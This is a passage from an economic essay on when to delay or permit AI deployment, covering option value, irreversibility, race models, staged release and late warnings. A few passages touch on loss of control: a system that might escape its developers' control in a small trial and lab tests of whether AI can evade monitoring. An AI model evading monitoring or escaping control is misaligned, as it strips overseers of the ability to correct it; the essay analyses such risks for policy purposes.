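| Evidence is a test with 50% detection and 40% false alarms | 22 | 12 | Release |

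With the other figures unchanged, releasing now is better once the immediate benefit exceeds 20 or the probability of safety exceeds 90%. The choice also depends on the quality of the evidence. Waiting is only slightly better than releasing now with the better test, and it is worse with the weaker one, because the government would release the system whatever the result and would lose the immediate benefit by waiting.

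The example also favours waiting because release is the only irreversible choice in it. Protective measures can be irreversible too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance of a danger that would cause a loss of 100 unless it buys the usual safeguard, which costs 20. If it buys now, it loses 20 for certain. If it can first learn the truth without any risk, it buys the safeguard only when needed, and its expected loss is 10. Here the ability to learn favours delaying protection, because the government can't recover the money once it is spent.

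Now suppose that, if the danger is real, there is a probability h that the catastrophe happens during the wait:

expected loss from waiting = 0.5 × [h × 100 + (1 − h) × 20] = 10 + 40h

Waiting is worse than buying now once h exceeds 25%. The option value of learning can support either side of a dispute about AI regulation, depending on h.

### Sunk spending against accumulated damage

The OECD points out that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. A fishing fleet is a standard example of a sunk cost, since its boats have few other uses. Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere and nobody can recover money spent on cleaner power stations. As the economist Charles Kolstad put it, a country that learns that climate damage is low "cannot instantly reduce the abatement capital stock".

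The calculations in Ha-Duong's survey disagree about how uncertainty and the prospect of learning should affect emission cuts. William Nordhaus found in 1994 that allowing for uncertainty raised the best rate of emission cuts by about 50%. Kolstad's results with a version of the same climate model suggested that, leaving catastrophic effects aside, sunk investment mattered more than irreversible climate change. In 1997 Alistair and David Ulph found that, for most values of their parameters, the prospect of better information justified smaller cuts now. Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg found that the best emissions over the next 20 to 40 years were roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved.

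In Ha-Duong's simpler model, a planner chooses between strong early emissions cuts and business as usual for two decades, learns in 2020 whether climate damage is high or low, and then chooses a stricter or looser ceiling on carbon dioxide. In most of his cases, the risk of irreversible warming outweighed the risk of wasted investment. The option value of early cuts was about half of their apparent cost compared with business as usual.

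Webster (2002), in *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy*, showed that in the general case, the ability to learn later can justify either a stricter or a looser policy today, so the disagreement is not just a matter of different data. The argument that regulators should wait because they will know more later is therefore incomplete, even if they will in fact know more.

Kolstad's exception for catastrophic effects matters for AI because a model of gradual damage that society can adjust to is of little use for understanding a sudden loss that rules out any later adjustment. The climate results apply better to documented harms such as fraud, where damage accumulates and governments can respond.

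Another of Kolstad's findings may apply more directly to AI. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, he suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can make the economy more flexible. An AI rule that expires unless legislators renew it would likewise be easier to correct if it proved mistaken. But it could lapse at the wrong time, after companies had become more influential or voters had lost interest.

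### When expected learning makes people more cautious

Larry Epstein gave a general test in 1980 for whether the prospect of better information should change what people do today. Gollier and colleagues applied it to a society that uses a substance without knowing how harmful it is. Use in both periods adds up, and the harm arrives in the second. Research results come in between, so people can adjust their later use. The society solves this problem:

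max over c₁ of u(c₁) + E over y of {max over c₂ of E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | y]}

Here c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two periods, x is the harm per unit, δ is the share of the first period's use that remains toxic, and y is the research result. The functions u and v measure how much people value what they have in each period.

Expected research has two opposite effects on early use. It lets people put off sacrifices, since they can cut back later if the news is bad. But because they will act on the results, the risk they take later will depend on what researchers find. This makes their future more variable, and they may want to enter it with less toxic material already built up.

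Epstein's test compares these effects through the value of a little more early consumption. Better information lowers early use exactly when that marginal value is a concave function of the probabilities, meaning that spreading beliefs out lowers its average. Since this is hard to check in practice, Gollier and colleagues looked for a condition on people's preferences and found that learning leads to earlier precaution only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

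−v‴ ÷ v″ > 2 × (−v″ ÷ v′)

The left-hand side is prudence, which measures how much people increase their saving when their future income becomes riskier. The right-hand side contains risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike gambles.

For a family of utility functions that economists often use, a single number γ measures risk aversion, and the condition reduces to γ < 1. At γ = 1, expected learning does not change early use. At γ = 2, a society that expects better research should use more of the substance now than one that expects none. Economists often assume values of 1 or more, so many of their models imply less early precaution when better research is expected.

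Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". The answer is basically the same whether or not the society can undo its earlier use, so irreversibility alone does not determine it. They compare a society that expects research with one that does not, so their result weakens only the claim that expected research is itself a reason for more caution. A society with γ = 2 may still have good reason to use very little of the substance if the likely harm is large.

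### What is hard to undo in AI

The release example fits best when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download and copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model that runs only on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw, though withdrawal cannot undo past harm or recover stolen weights.

Dependence builds up more slowly. A hospital that reorganises its work around an AI system and lets its staff's skills decline will lose more by switching the system off than it would have lost by never adopting it. The total loss from a shutdown grows as more organisations do the same, so a government that could easily have restricted a system in its first year may find that politically impossible by its fifth.

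Early restrictions also have lasting effects. Laws are slow to repeal, and officials and companies that have adapted to a rule may defend it after it has stopped being useful. Money spent on safeguards cannot be recovered. The benefits of a delayed technology may arrive eventually, but people who die in the meantime will not receive them.

Most of these costs vary in how hard they are to reverse. A country can repeal a bad law or rebuild lost skills with enough effort, but nobody can recall published model weights or reverse human extinction. Treating every lasting effect as equally permanent would seem to give a reason to delay almost any policy.

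### Delay and the people now living

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the strongest case that waiting causes irreversible losses. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent some of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

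In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 97.1%

If success added only 20 years of life, the limit on acceptable risk would be 33.3%. The argument for accepting a very large risk therefore depends on superintelligence ending ageing, which nobody has shown to be possible.

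That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows safety research to reduce p over time, so that each year of delay makes the launch safer but costs the lives of people who die before it. The best delays, when people value future years of life as much as present ones, include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
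| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is best when research is fast enough to be worth the time but not so fast that the risk soon disappears. Discounting the future by 3% a year changes some of the results a great deal. For instance, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

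These short delays depend on a doubtful death rate. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year before the launch, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. In his model, the best time to launch is when:

yearly fall in p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, his value of m₀ gives the eight months in the table. The actual death rate gives about 11 years. The correct figure is somewhat lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. But under the paper's own model, a cautious delay in this case would last for years.

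Bostrom recognises that leaving out future generations affects the result, because extinction risk becomes a central concern once they are counted. He planned to treat the perspective that includes them separately.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he often prefers to reach that point quickly and then pause before full deployment. He adds safety tests to this model, so the launch date depends on their results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because reassuring results make an earlier launch worthwhile. Testing increases expected utility in both scenarios, but he notes that the gain depends on decision-makers being willing and able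 to respond to the results.

The paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A brief moratorium might become permanent. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If work on chips and algorithms continued during the pause, AI might advance abruptly when the pause ended. Development might also move to less careful organisations or countries.

### When a rival may not wait

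That last possibility can undo the argument for waiting even when the evidence is good. Suppose that while the government holds back its system, there is a probability r that someone else releases an equivalent one before the safety results are in. The government then misses the immediate benefit of 10 but still shares in the later gain or loss, which is worth 12 on average:

value of waiting = (1 − r) × 32 + r × 12 = 32 − 20r

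Releasing now is worth 22, so waiting is the worse choice once r exceeds 50%. The quasi-option value falls from 20 to 20 × (1 − r), because the government can use what it learns only if nobody else has already made the choice.

The threshold is lower for someone who cares only about their own share. If the rival kept all the gain while everyone suffered the loss, the value of waiting would be 32 − 52r, and a probability of 19% would justify releasing first. A government acting for the whole world and a company acting for its shareholders could agree on the safety evidence and the estimate of r and still choose differently.

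Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that in a race to artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual task that people can do, the second mover's value of waiting is "effectively zero". His model has two states. π is the probability that the winner's system is safe, V is the value of a safe system, S is the share of V that goes to the loser, I is the cost of deployment, and D is the loss that both suffer from a catastrophe:

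payoff to the first mover = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff to the second mover = SπV − (1 − π)D

As in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the expected cost of catastrophe cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Each state prefers to go first whenever V, the value of the prize, is greater than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], where I is the cost of deployment, S is the second mover's share of the prize and π is the probability that deployment doesn't cause a catastrophe. This is true however large D, the loss from a catastrophe, is. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment is free (I = 0), π is 80% and V is 40. If D is 1,000, the first mover's payoff is 32 − 200 = −168 and the second mover's is −200. Each state would rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

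Tan's algebra is correct for the comparison it makes, but it assumes that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. If the other state deploys only with probability r, and the payoff is zero when neither deploys, the expected payoff from waiting is −200r. Going first is then better only if r is above 84%. When each state is fairly confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to deploy, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. If D were 10,000, a state would need to be more than 98% sure that its rival would deploy.

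So Tan's model does not show that racing is the only stable outcome. Two sides that fear each other can end up in the race he describes, but they can avoid it if each is confident that the other will hold back. The patent-race literature he builds on includes a similar case, in which great uncertainty leads rival firms to delay investing even though the winner takes all.

Tan's result also depends on the winner taking almost everything, an assumption he supports mainly by citing researchers who expect the first general AI to dominate. If the loser were guaranteed half the value, the threshold for deploying early would become infinite, so Tan suggests a treaty to share the gains.

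He also proposes making whoever deploys first privately liable for a catastrophe. His formula for the necessary liability is wrong, because it falls to zero when the winner takes everything, the case that worries him most. By his own equations, the liability in that case would have to be at least the whole social loss. No company or state could pay for human extinction, so liability could work only through a payment made in advance, such as the collateral he mentions.

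In Tan's most troubling result, a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's gets an additional advantage from going first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the probabilities it assigns to each system being safe. If it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%, a D of 1,000 adds 100 units to the advantage. Evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than people thought could then make the state hurry.

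Monitoring could restore some of the value of waiting. If inspectors could show that a rival was years from being able to deploy, the leading state could use that time to test its system. But Tan expects monitoring to work less well as the race nears its end, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing.

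## Whether learning about AI harms needs delay or deployment

The release example, in which waiting was worth 32 units and immediate release 22, assumed that the government would find out whether its AI system was safe even if nobody used it. If only real use can reveal the danger, waiting produces no evidence and is worth 12, so the government should release the system immediately. If it could also withdraw the system after a bad first period, immediate release would be worth 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 42.

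Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes lab learning, in which people discover harms by testing a system before release, from learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through real use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". The open letter of 2023 instead called for a pause during which experts would write safety rules.

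### When evidence arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology when evidence about its dangers arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If there is a disaster, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. Sectors still using the old technology escape harm. Sectors using the new one switch back if they can, but each has a probability η of being unable to, in which case it suffers damage from then on.

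Society starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming. While none arrives, Bayes' rule lowers it:

rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

The equation is easier to use with odds, the probability that a disaster is coming divided by the probability that it is not. After t quiet years, the odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λt).

Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 20% probability that a disaster is coming. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10%, because they also wanted to count lesser misuses. They set λ at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Five years without a disaster lower the odds from 0.25 to 0.195, a probability of about 16%, and twenty years lower the probability to about 8%.

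Quiet years are weak evidence because they are likely either way. Even if a disaster is coming, there is a 78% chance that it will not arrive in the first five years. The inference also depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows for AI. If disasters typically arrived within a year, five quiet years would cut the probability that one is coming from 20% to 0.2%. If they typically took a century, it would fall only to 19%. And if the danger appears only once systems become more capable, quiet years with weaker systems are even weaker evidence.

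A planner acting for society should move a sector to the new technology when:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ ÷ (ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the size of the damage, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left-hand side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right-hand side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the total loss to the sector, now and later, if that happens.

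In the paper's example, α is 1, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back (η = 0.5), and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, it produces 13% more than the old one after 20 years without a disaster. A sector whose damage would equal its output has an expected loss of about 11% of the old technology's yearly output, less than the 13% gain, so it should switch. A sector facing twice that damage has an expected loss of about 27% and should wait.

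The formula gives these results for the whole economy:

| Quiet years | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, new technology growing 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have switched, new technology growing 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower-growth case and almost 60 in the faster-growth case. Faster growth can therefore call for slower adoption. When the technology grows faster, a few sectors start earlier because it soon outperforms the old one, but from about year 22 fewer sectors should be using it than in the slower-growth case. Damage rises with the technology's quality, so a disaster does more harm when growth is faster. Faster growth also moves more of the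 benefits into the distant future, so a short delay loses less of their total value.

This result requires the damage to be at least as large as the new technology's output. In sectors with smaller damage, faster growth calls for more adoption. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large lengthens the best delay.

Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner, because they bear only some of the damage. In one of the paper's illustrations, a firm bears the square root of the damage it does, so it counts damage of 4 as 2. Under the formula, firms then reach full adoption about 13 years too early when the technology grows by 2.6% a year and 19 years too early when it grows by 3.8%. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable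 for social media companies. Taxing every sector equally can delay adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely while the others must wait until a set date.

### When only use reveals the harm

In Gans's model, waiting without using AI reveals nothing about whether it is harmful. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods, from none (0) to full use (1). Full use yields a benefit b in each period and causes damage d if AI is harmful, and β is the weight on the second period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of use, so full use is certain to reveal it. Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. Without any learning, the planner should adopt when 1 − 3μ is positive, where μ is the probability that AI is harmful. This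 means adopting when μ is below 33%.

If the planner can withdraw AI after the first period, full use is worth:

(b − μd) + β(1 − μ)b = 1.9 − 3.9μ

The second term is the later benefit, which society receives only if AI proves safe. The total is positive when μ is below 49%. When μ is between 33% and 49%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to pursue the benefit in the second.

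If nobody can withdraw AI, the planner has to live with the first period's level of use, x, whatever the evidence shows. As long as no news of harm leads to full use in the second period, the value is:

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The last part is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because nothing comes to light, and zero when x is 1, because no choice is left. The best first-period use is:

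x = [b − μd + βμ(d − b)] ÷ [2βμ(d − b)]

The planner should adopt fully when μ is at or below b ÷ [(1 + β)d − βb], which is 21% in the example. Between 21% and about 37.5%, the planner should adopt partially, and above that, not at all.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Full use | Full use | Full use |
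| 30% | Full use | Full use | 59% use |
| 35% | No use | Full use | 46% use |
| 45% | No use | Full use | No use |
| 60% | No use | No use | No use |

The January 2024 draft contains errors in some of these formulas. In the threshold for the reversible case, the denominator is printed as d − βb, but the draft's payoffs imply d + βb. The printed formula puts the threshold at 90%, so a planner who puts the probability at 60% would adopt AI at an expected loss of 0.44. At a probability of 30%, the printed formula for partial use gives 77% instead of 59%, and the draft puts the limit for any use at 42% instead of 37.5%. These errors do not change the direction in which learning pushes the planner. In the abstract of the version published in Economic Policy, Gans (2025) again concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is potentially reversible.

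The draft sums up the effect of learning on first-period use in four cases:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Optimists are planners who would adopt even if no learning were possible, which in the example means they put the probability of harm below 33%. In the reversible case, lab learning doesn't change their decision, because early use neither speeds up the lab's work nor limits what they can do later. In the irreversible case, it gives them a reason to wait, which is the quasi-option value in the release example. If the lab is certain to find any harm during the first period, the threshold for immediate adoption falls from 33% to 21%. If it finds half of all harms, the threshold is 26%.

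Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay therefore depends on society being able to learn about a technology's harms without using it. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. They leave to future work the possibilities that early adoption might help society learn or might increase the risk.

### Testing the two models on catastrophe

In Gans's model, learning by doing is worthwhile only at much lower probabilities of harm when the damage is very large. With damage of 100 instead of 3, a planner who cannot learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 1%. If adoption is reversible, learning raises that threshold to 1.9 ÷ 100.9, or about 1.9%. If it is irreversible, immediate full use makes sense only below 0.5%, and some use only below 1.2%. In the reversible case, the prospect of learning can raise the acceptable probability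 by at most a factor of 1 + β, or 1.9, however large the damage.

That limit comes from having only two periods. If the benefits of safe AI continued forever, the later periods would have a combined weight of 9 instead of 0.9, and the reversible threshold with damage of 100 would be 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%. So a long future can justify a considerable risk if society survives the first harm and can stop it after one period.

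That condition does not hold for many catastrophes. If a system kills everyone, nobody is left to withdraw it, so the damage would have to include everything lost afterwards. Gans also assumes that damage is proportional to use, so a trial at 1% of full scale does 1% of the harm. That seems reasonable for a tutoring program that weakens students' skills, but a system able to escape its developers' control might cause the whole loss in one small trial.

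Computer scientists face a similar problem when they design learning systems. Many algorithms try uncertain options because the results may be useful, but that is a bad rule when one error is fatal. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely later. He argues that systems that can decline to act should prefer inaction when the evidence is insufficient.

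Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a different problem with catastrophe, because its formula gives a finite delay for any finite damage. In the 2.6% case, a sector whose damage would be 100 times its output should adopt the technology after about 93 years without a disaster. The formula assumes that extra consumption can offset damage one for one, which they acknowledge may not hold for existential risk. Their planner can also learn from a disaster without suffering from it, because the disaster arrives on the same date even if no sector has adopted the technology. That may be plausible for a misuse that shows up in a few early applications. But if the catastrophe happens only because people deploy a powerful system, holding the system back prevents the disaster without revealing whether it would have happened.

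*Dark Speculation* (2025) notes another gap in the model, which assumes that regulators already know how much damage a disaster would do in each sector and learn only whether one is coming. For AI catastrophe, the size of the loss is also in dispute, and a regulator who overestimated it would delay too long.

### Which harms a laboratory can find

Some documented harms are hard to discover before release because they depend on how millions of people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. A laboratory test can show whether a program writes a convincing essay, but not how schools will change their exams once every pupil has it. Early effects can also make a technology look worse or better than it turns out to be. Gans suggests that generative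 AI might make students less motivated at first and later give them new, more personal ways of learning, and that a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test might have broader effects on behaviour.

Laboratory testing works better when the thing being tested behaves much the same outside the laboratory. Gans gives drugs, medical treatments and building codes as examples, and he expects existing rules to cover AI in those fields. Some dangerous AI abilities can also be tested this way. A developer can check whether a model helps people break into computers without releasing it to the public. The evaluation gap makes a reassuring result less reliable, but an alarming one is still useful.

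Loss of control falls partly under each assumption. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a system can evade monitoring. But they may learn only from deployment whether it would do so after months of real work with access to money and other systems. Laboratory tests also aren't always isolated from the outside world, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Gans thinks we are unlikely to learn about most AI harms without deployment, and the evidence supports this better for social effects than for dangerous abilities. In his summary, he accepts that the case for delay holds for non-existential risks when evidence can surface without deployment, and he says that irreversible adoption makes more reliable lab learning desirable. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments that find harms while the damage can still be limited.

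He also looks at policies that would make harm easier to correct. A government could spend money in advance to limit damage, for example through social security for displaced workers or better computer security. In his reversible case, this makes learning by doing less valuable, because there is less damage left to avoid. He wants governments to fund several kinds of AI research, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant kind turns out to be harmful. He cites the nuclear industry, which settled on reactor designs for military reasons and then found it hard to change course.

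His planner is a single decision-maker, but each country sets its own AI policy. One country's experience with AI in schools can benefit every other country, so each has a reason to let the others try first, and together they may learn too little.

### What a delay has to produce

A pause is worthwhile only if something useful happens during it. It might reveal how dangerous a system is, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, or give researchers time to make the system safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the second possibility, with a regulator that promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how far AI development falls behind schedule. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

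Gan distinguishes the danger of running a powerful model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slowing down doesn't make each move safer, and it adds months of exposure to the models already running. A pause without productive safety research could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

His numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. That would take about 17 months if the company put all its computing power into safety research. The regulator allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months in total. Research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as assumed, or no policy can meet both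 the risk limit and the delay limit.

Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original development path. The company's computing power doubles every six months, which shortens the delay this requires. A company that starts a year late can match the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two years. At the assumed productivity, the version with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research and reduces that value by 4.1%. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be valuable before anyone chose the length of a pause.

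### Learning from a limited release

A developer can release a system to a few people and watch what happens, rather than withhold it or release it to everyone. Bengio and colleagues list staged release to limited groups of users among the measures that reduce risk. In Gans's reversible case, a small trial is never the best choice, because using AI at 1% of full scale has only a 1% chance of revealing harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users reveal the most, which makes small trials worthwhile.

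In their model, a company can test a system on a limited number of people in the first period and decide about general release in the second. Λ is the expected later gain from having the information, divided by the expected net harm of adding one more test user now. Suppose that the chance of learning something equals the square root of the share of the population in the test. The best share is then:

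test share = (Λ ÷ 2)²

If Λ is 0.2, the test should include 1% of the population and has a 10% chance of producing information. If each test user caused ten times as much harm and the gain from information stayed the same, the test should include only 0.01% of the population and would have a 1% chance of producing information. As the possible harm grows, the recommended test quickly becomes too small to reveal much.

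Companies would run larger tests than society wants, because they ignore some of the harm and tend to be more optimistic. A tax on harm cannot fully correct this when the regulator doesn't know how optimistic each company is. An optimistic company expects to pay little under a tax on actual harm, and if the tax depended on companies' stated beliefs, they would claim to be more pessimistic than they were. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the test's size directly and then approve or withdraw the system. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about risks.

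They assume that the regulator can reverse the first release. For irreversible releases, they give the second period no weight, so testing has no value, and the regulator allows any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms and bans the rest. This conclusion is too strong, because even if nobody can take a system away from its first users, the regulator can still decide whether everyone else should get it. In Gans's example, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 35% does best by starting with 46% use, although adoption is irreversible. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the regulator can't limit use to one group and learn from it first.

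Regulators may not know what a company is learning, or whether it is learning anything. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the rule that works best in the worst case. That rule lets a company experiment freely up to a fixed limit and then stops it, however confident it has become. Suppose a company will continue as long as it thinks the probability of danger is below 30%, while society would want it to stop above 10%. If months without an accident keep the company's estimate at 20%, then without the limit it will carry on indefinitely against society's interests. Koh and Sanguanmoo expect this pattern when harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of disasters makes people steadily more optimistic. Under this rule, the regulator should raise the limit only when its own estimate of the danger changes.

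Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology with some dangers that wider use may reveal and others that appear only after years, however widely people use it. A company can expand the technology but cannot scale it back. The rule that performs best in the worst case is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows probably has evidence of danger, and since it cares less about harm than society does, society would want it to slow down too. The drawback is that a company with private evidence of safety has to wait until the regulator is convinced.

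Of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show what form the limit should take but do not calculate a level for AI. If the regulator's estimate of the danger is badly wrong, the limit will be wrong too.

Staged release can protect people as well as produce evidence. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of a new AI model as a contest between a defender and an attacker. Public release gives both sides the model, while early access for the defender leaves the attacker one generation behind. For five models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the outcome depended on the gap between the two sides rather than on how capable the newest model was. Giving defenders early access was the best choice across the range of costs analyzed, although the best length of the head start varied.

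Releasing a model first to the group it is best to protect may not produce the best evidence about its harms. Security teams can use a head start to repair their systems, but they probably won't use the model as criminals would, and their experience reveals little about how ordinary users will come to depend on it. A trial with a wider range of people would produce better evidence about those harms but would also expose more people to them.

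## Warnings that come too late to use

A staged release may reveal a danger while it still affects few people, but the discovery helps only if there is time to act on it. A warning is useful only if:

date of the warning + lead time < point of no return

Lead time is how long people need to recognise a warning, decide on a response and put it into effect. The point of no return is the last moment a protective measure could begin and still work, and it can come well before any harm. If a tanker in a narrow channel needs two miles to stop, it passes its point of no return two miles from the rocks. A lookout who first sees the rocks from one mile away gives an accurate warning, but too late to prevent the collision.

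The same warning may come too late for one protective measure and early enough for another, because measures take different amounts of time to carry out and stop being useful at different points. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, while a government may need years to pass a law. Once thieves have copied the model's weights, switching off the company's version no longer stops them, but banks and hospitals can still strengthen their computer security.

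### What late warnings cost

The government in the earlier example puts the probability of danger at 10% and can spend 20 units on a safeguard to prevent a loss of 100. Its 80% test is worth 4.6 units if every result arrives in time. Suppose half of the true warnings arrive after the point of no return. The government knows the safeguard won't work after a late warning, so it doesn't buy it and loses 100.

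In 1,000 cases, the danger is real in 100 and the test catches 80, but only 40 of those warnings arrive in time. The government buys the safeguard in those 40 cases and after the 90 false alarms, which costs 130 × 20 = 2,600. In the other 60 dangerous cases it loses 60 × 100 = 6,000. Its average loss is 8.6, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 1.4. In general:

value of the test = 4.6 − 6.4 × share of true warnings that come late

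A late warning has the same effect as a missed danger, so this test has the same value as one that always warns in time but catches only 40% of dangers. Its value falls to zero once about 72% of true warnings come late. At that point, 1,000 cases produce fewer than 23 timely true warnings but still produce 90 false alarms, because a false alarm has no deadline to miss. A timely warning then raises the probability of danger only to 20%, the threshold for action.

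If the government can't tell that the point of no return has passed, it buys a useless safeguard after every late warning. The test then becomes worthless sooner, once about 58% of true warnings come late.

A government that puts the probability of danger at 30% is already above the action threshold. Without the test, it would buy the safeguard at once and lose 20. With the test on offer, it can also wait for the result and buy only after a warning:

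| Share of true warnings that come late | Value of the test to a government at 10% | Expected loss from waiting, for a government at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 21.8 |
| 75% | 0 | 26.6 |

Waiting beats acting at once only while fewer than about 41% of true warnings come late.

The government at 30% runs this risk because it doesn't know when the point of no return will arrive, and nobody knows that date for AI. If it knew the date, it could wait until just before then to decide. With half of true warnings coming late, hearing nothing by that date would leave the probability of danger at 22%, so the government would still buy the safeguard and lose 20, the same as if it had bought at the start. As long as the price didn't rise, waiting would never be worse than acting at once.

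Late warnings also change what a funder should try to improve. If half of true warnings come late, improving the test so that it catches 90% of dangers instead of 80% adds 0.4 units to the value for the government at 10%. Speeding up the response so that 40% of true warnings come late instead of 50% adds 0.64 units.

### The argument that AI warnings will be late

The argument that the timing condition may fail for AI has four premises:

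- An AI catastrophe would have a point of no return, after which no measure could prevent it.
- Evidence strong enough to persuade the people in charge will not appear until AI systems are nearly able to cause the catastrophe.
- From then on, the systems will become dangerous faster than governments and companies can respond.
- Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

If all four are true, a government that waits for persuasive evidence will act too late. To act in time, it would have to rely on weaker evidence or respond much faster.

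Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a similar argument from the study of complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce results that nobody can predict from the parts alone. They compare AI with a pandemic, where lockdowns and border closures work best at the start, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the virus has spread. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken even as the evidence improves. The comparison is limited because epidemiologists can estimate how long they have from the many epidemics they have observed, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

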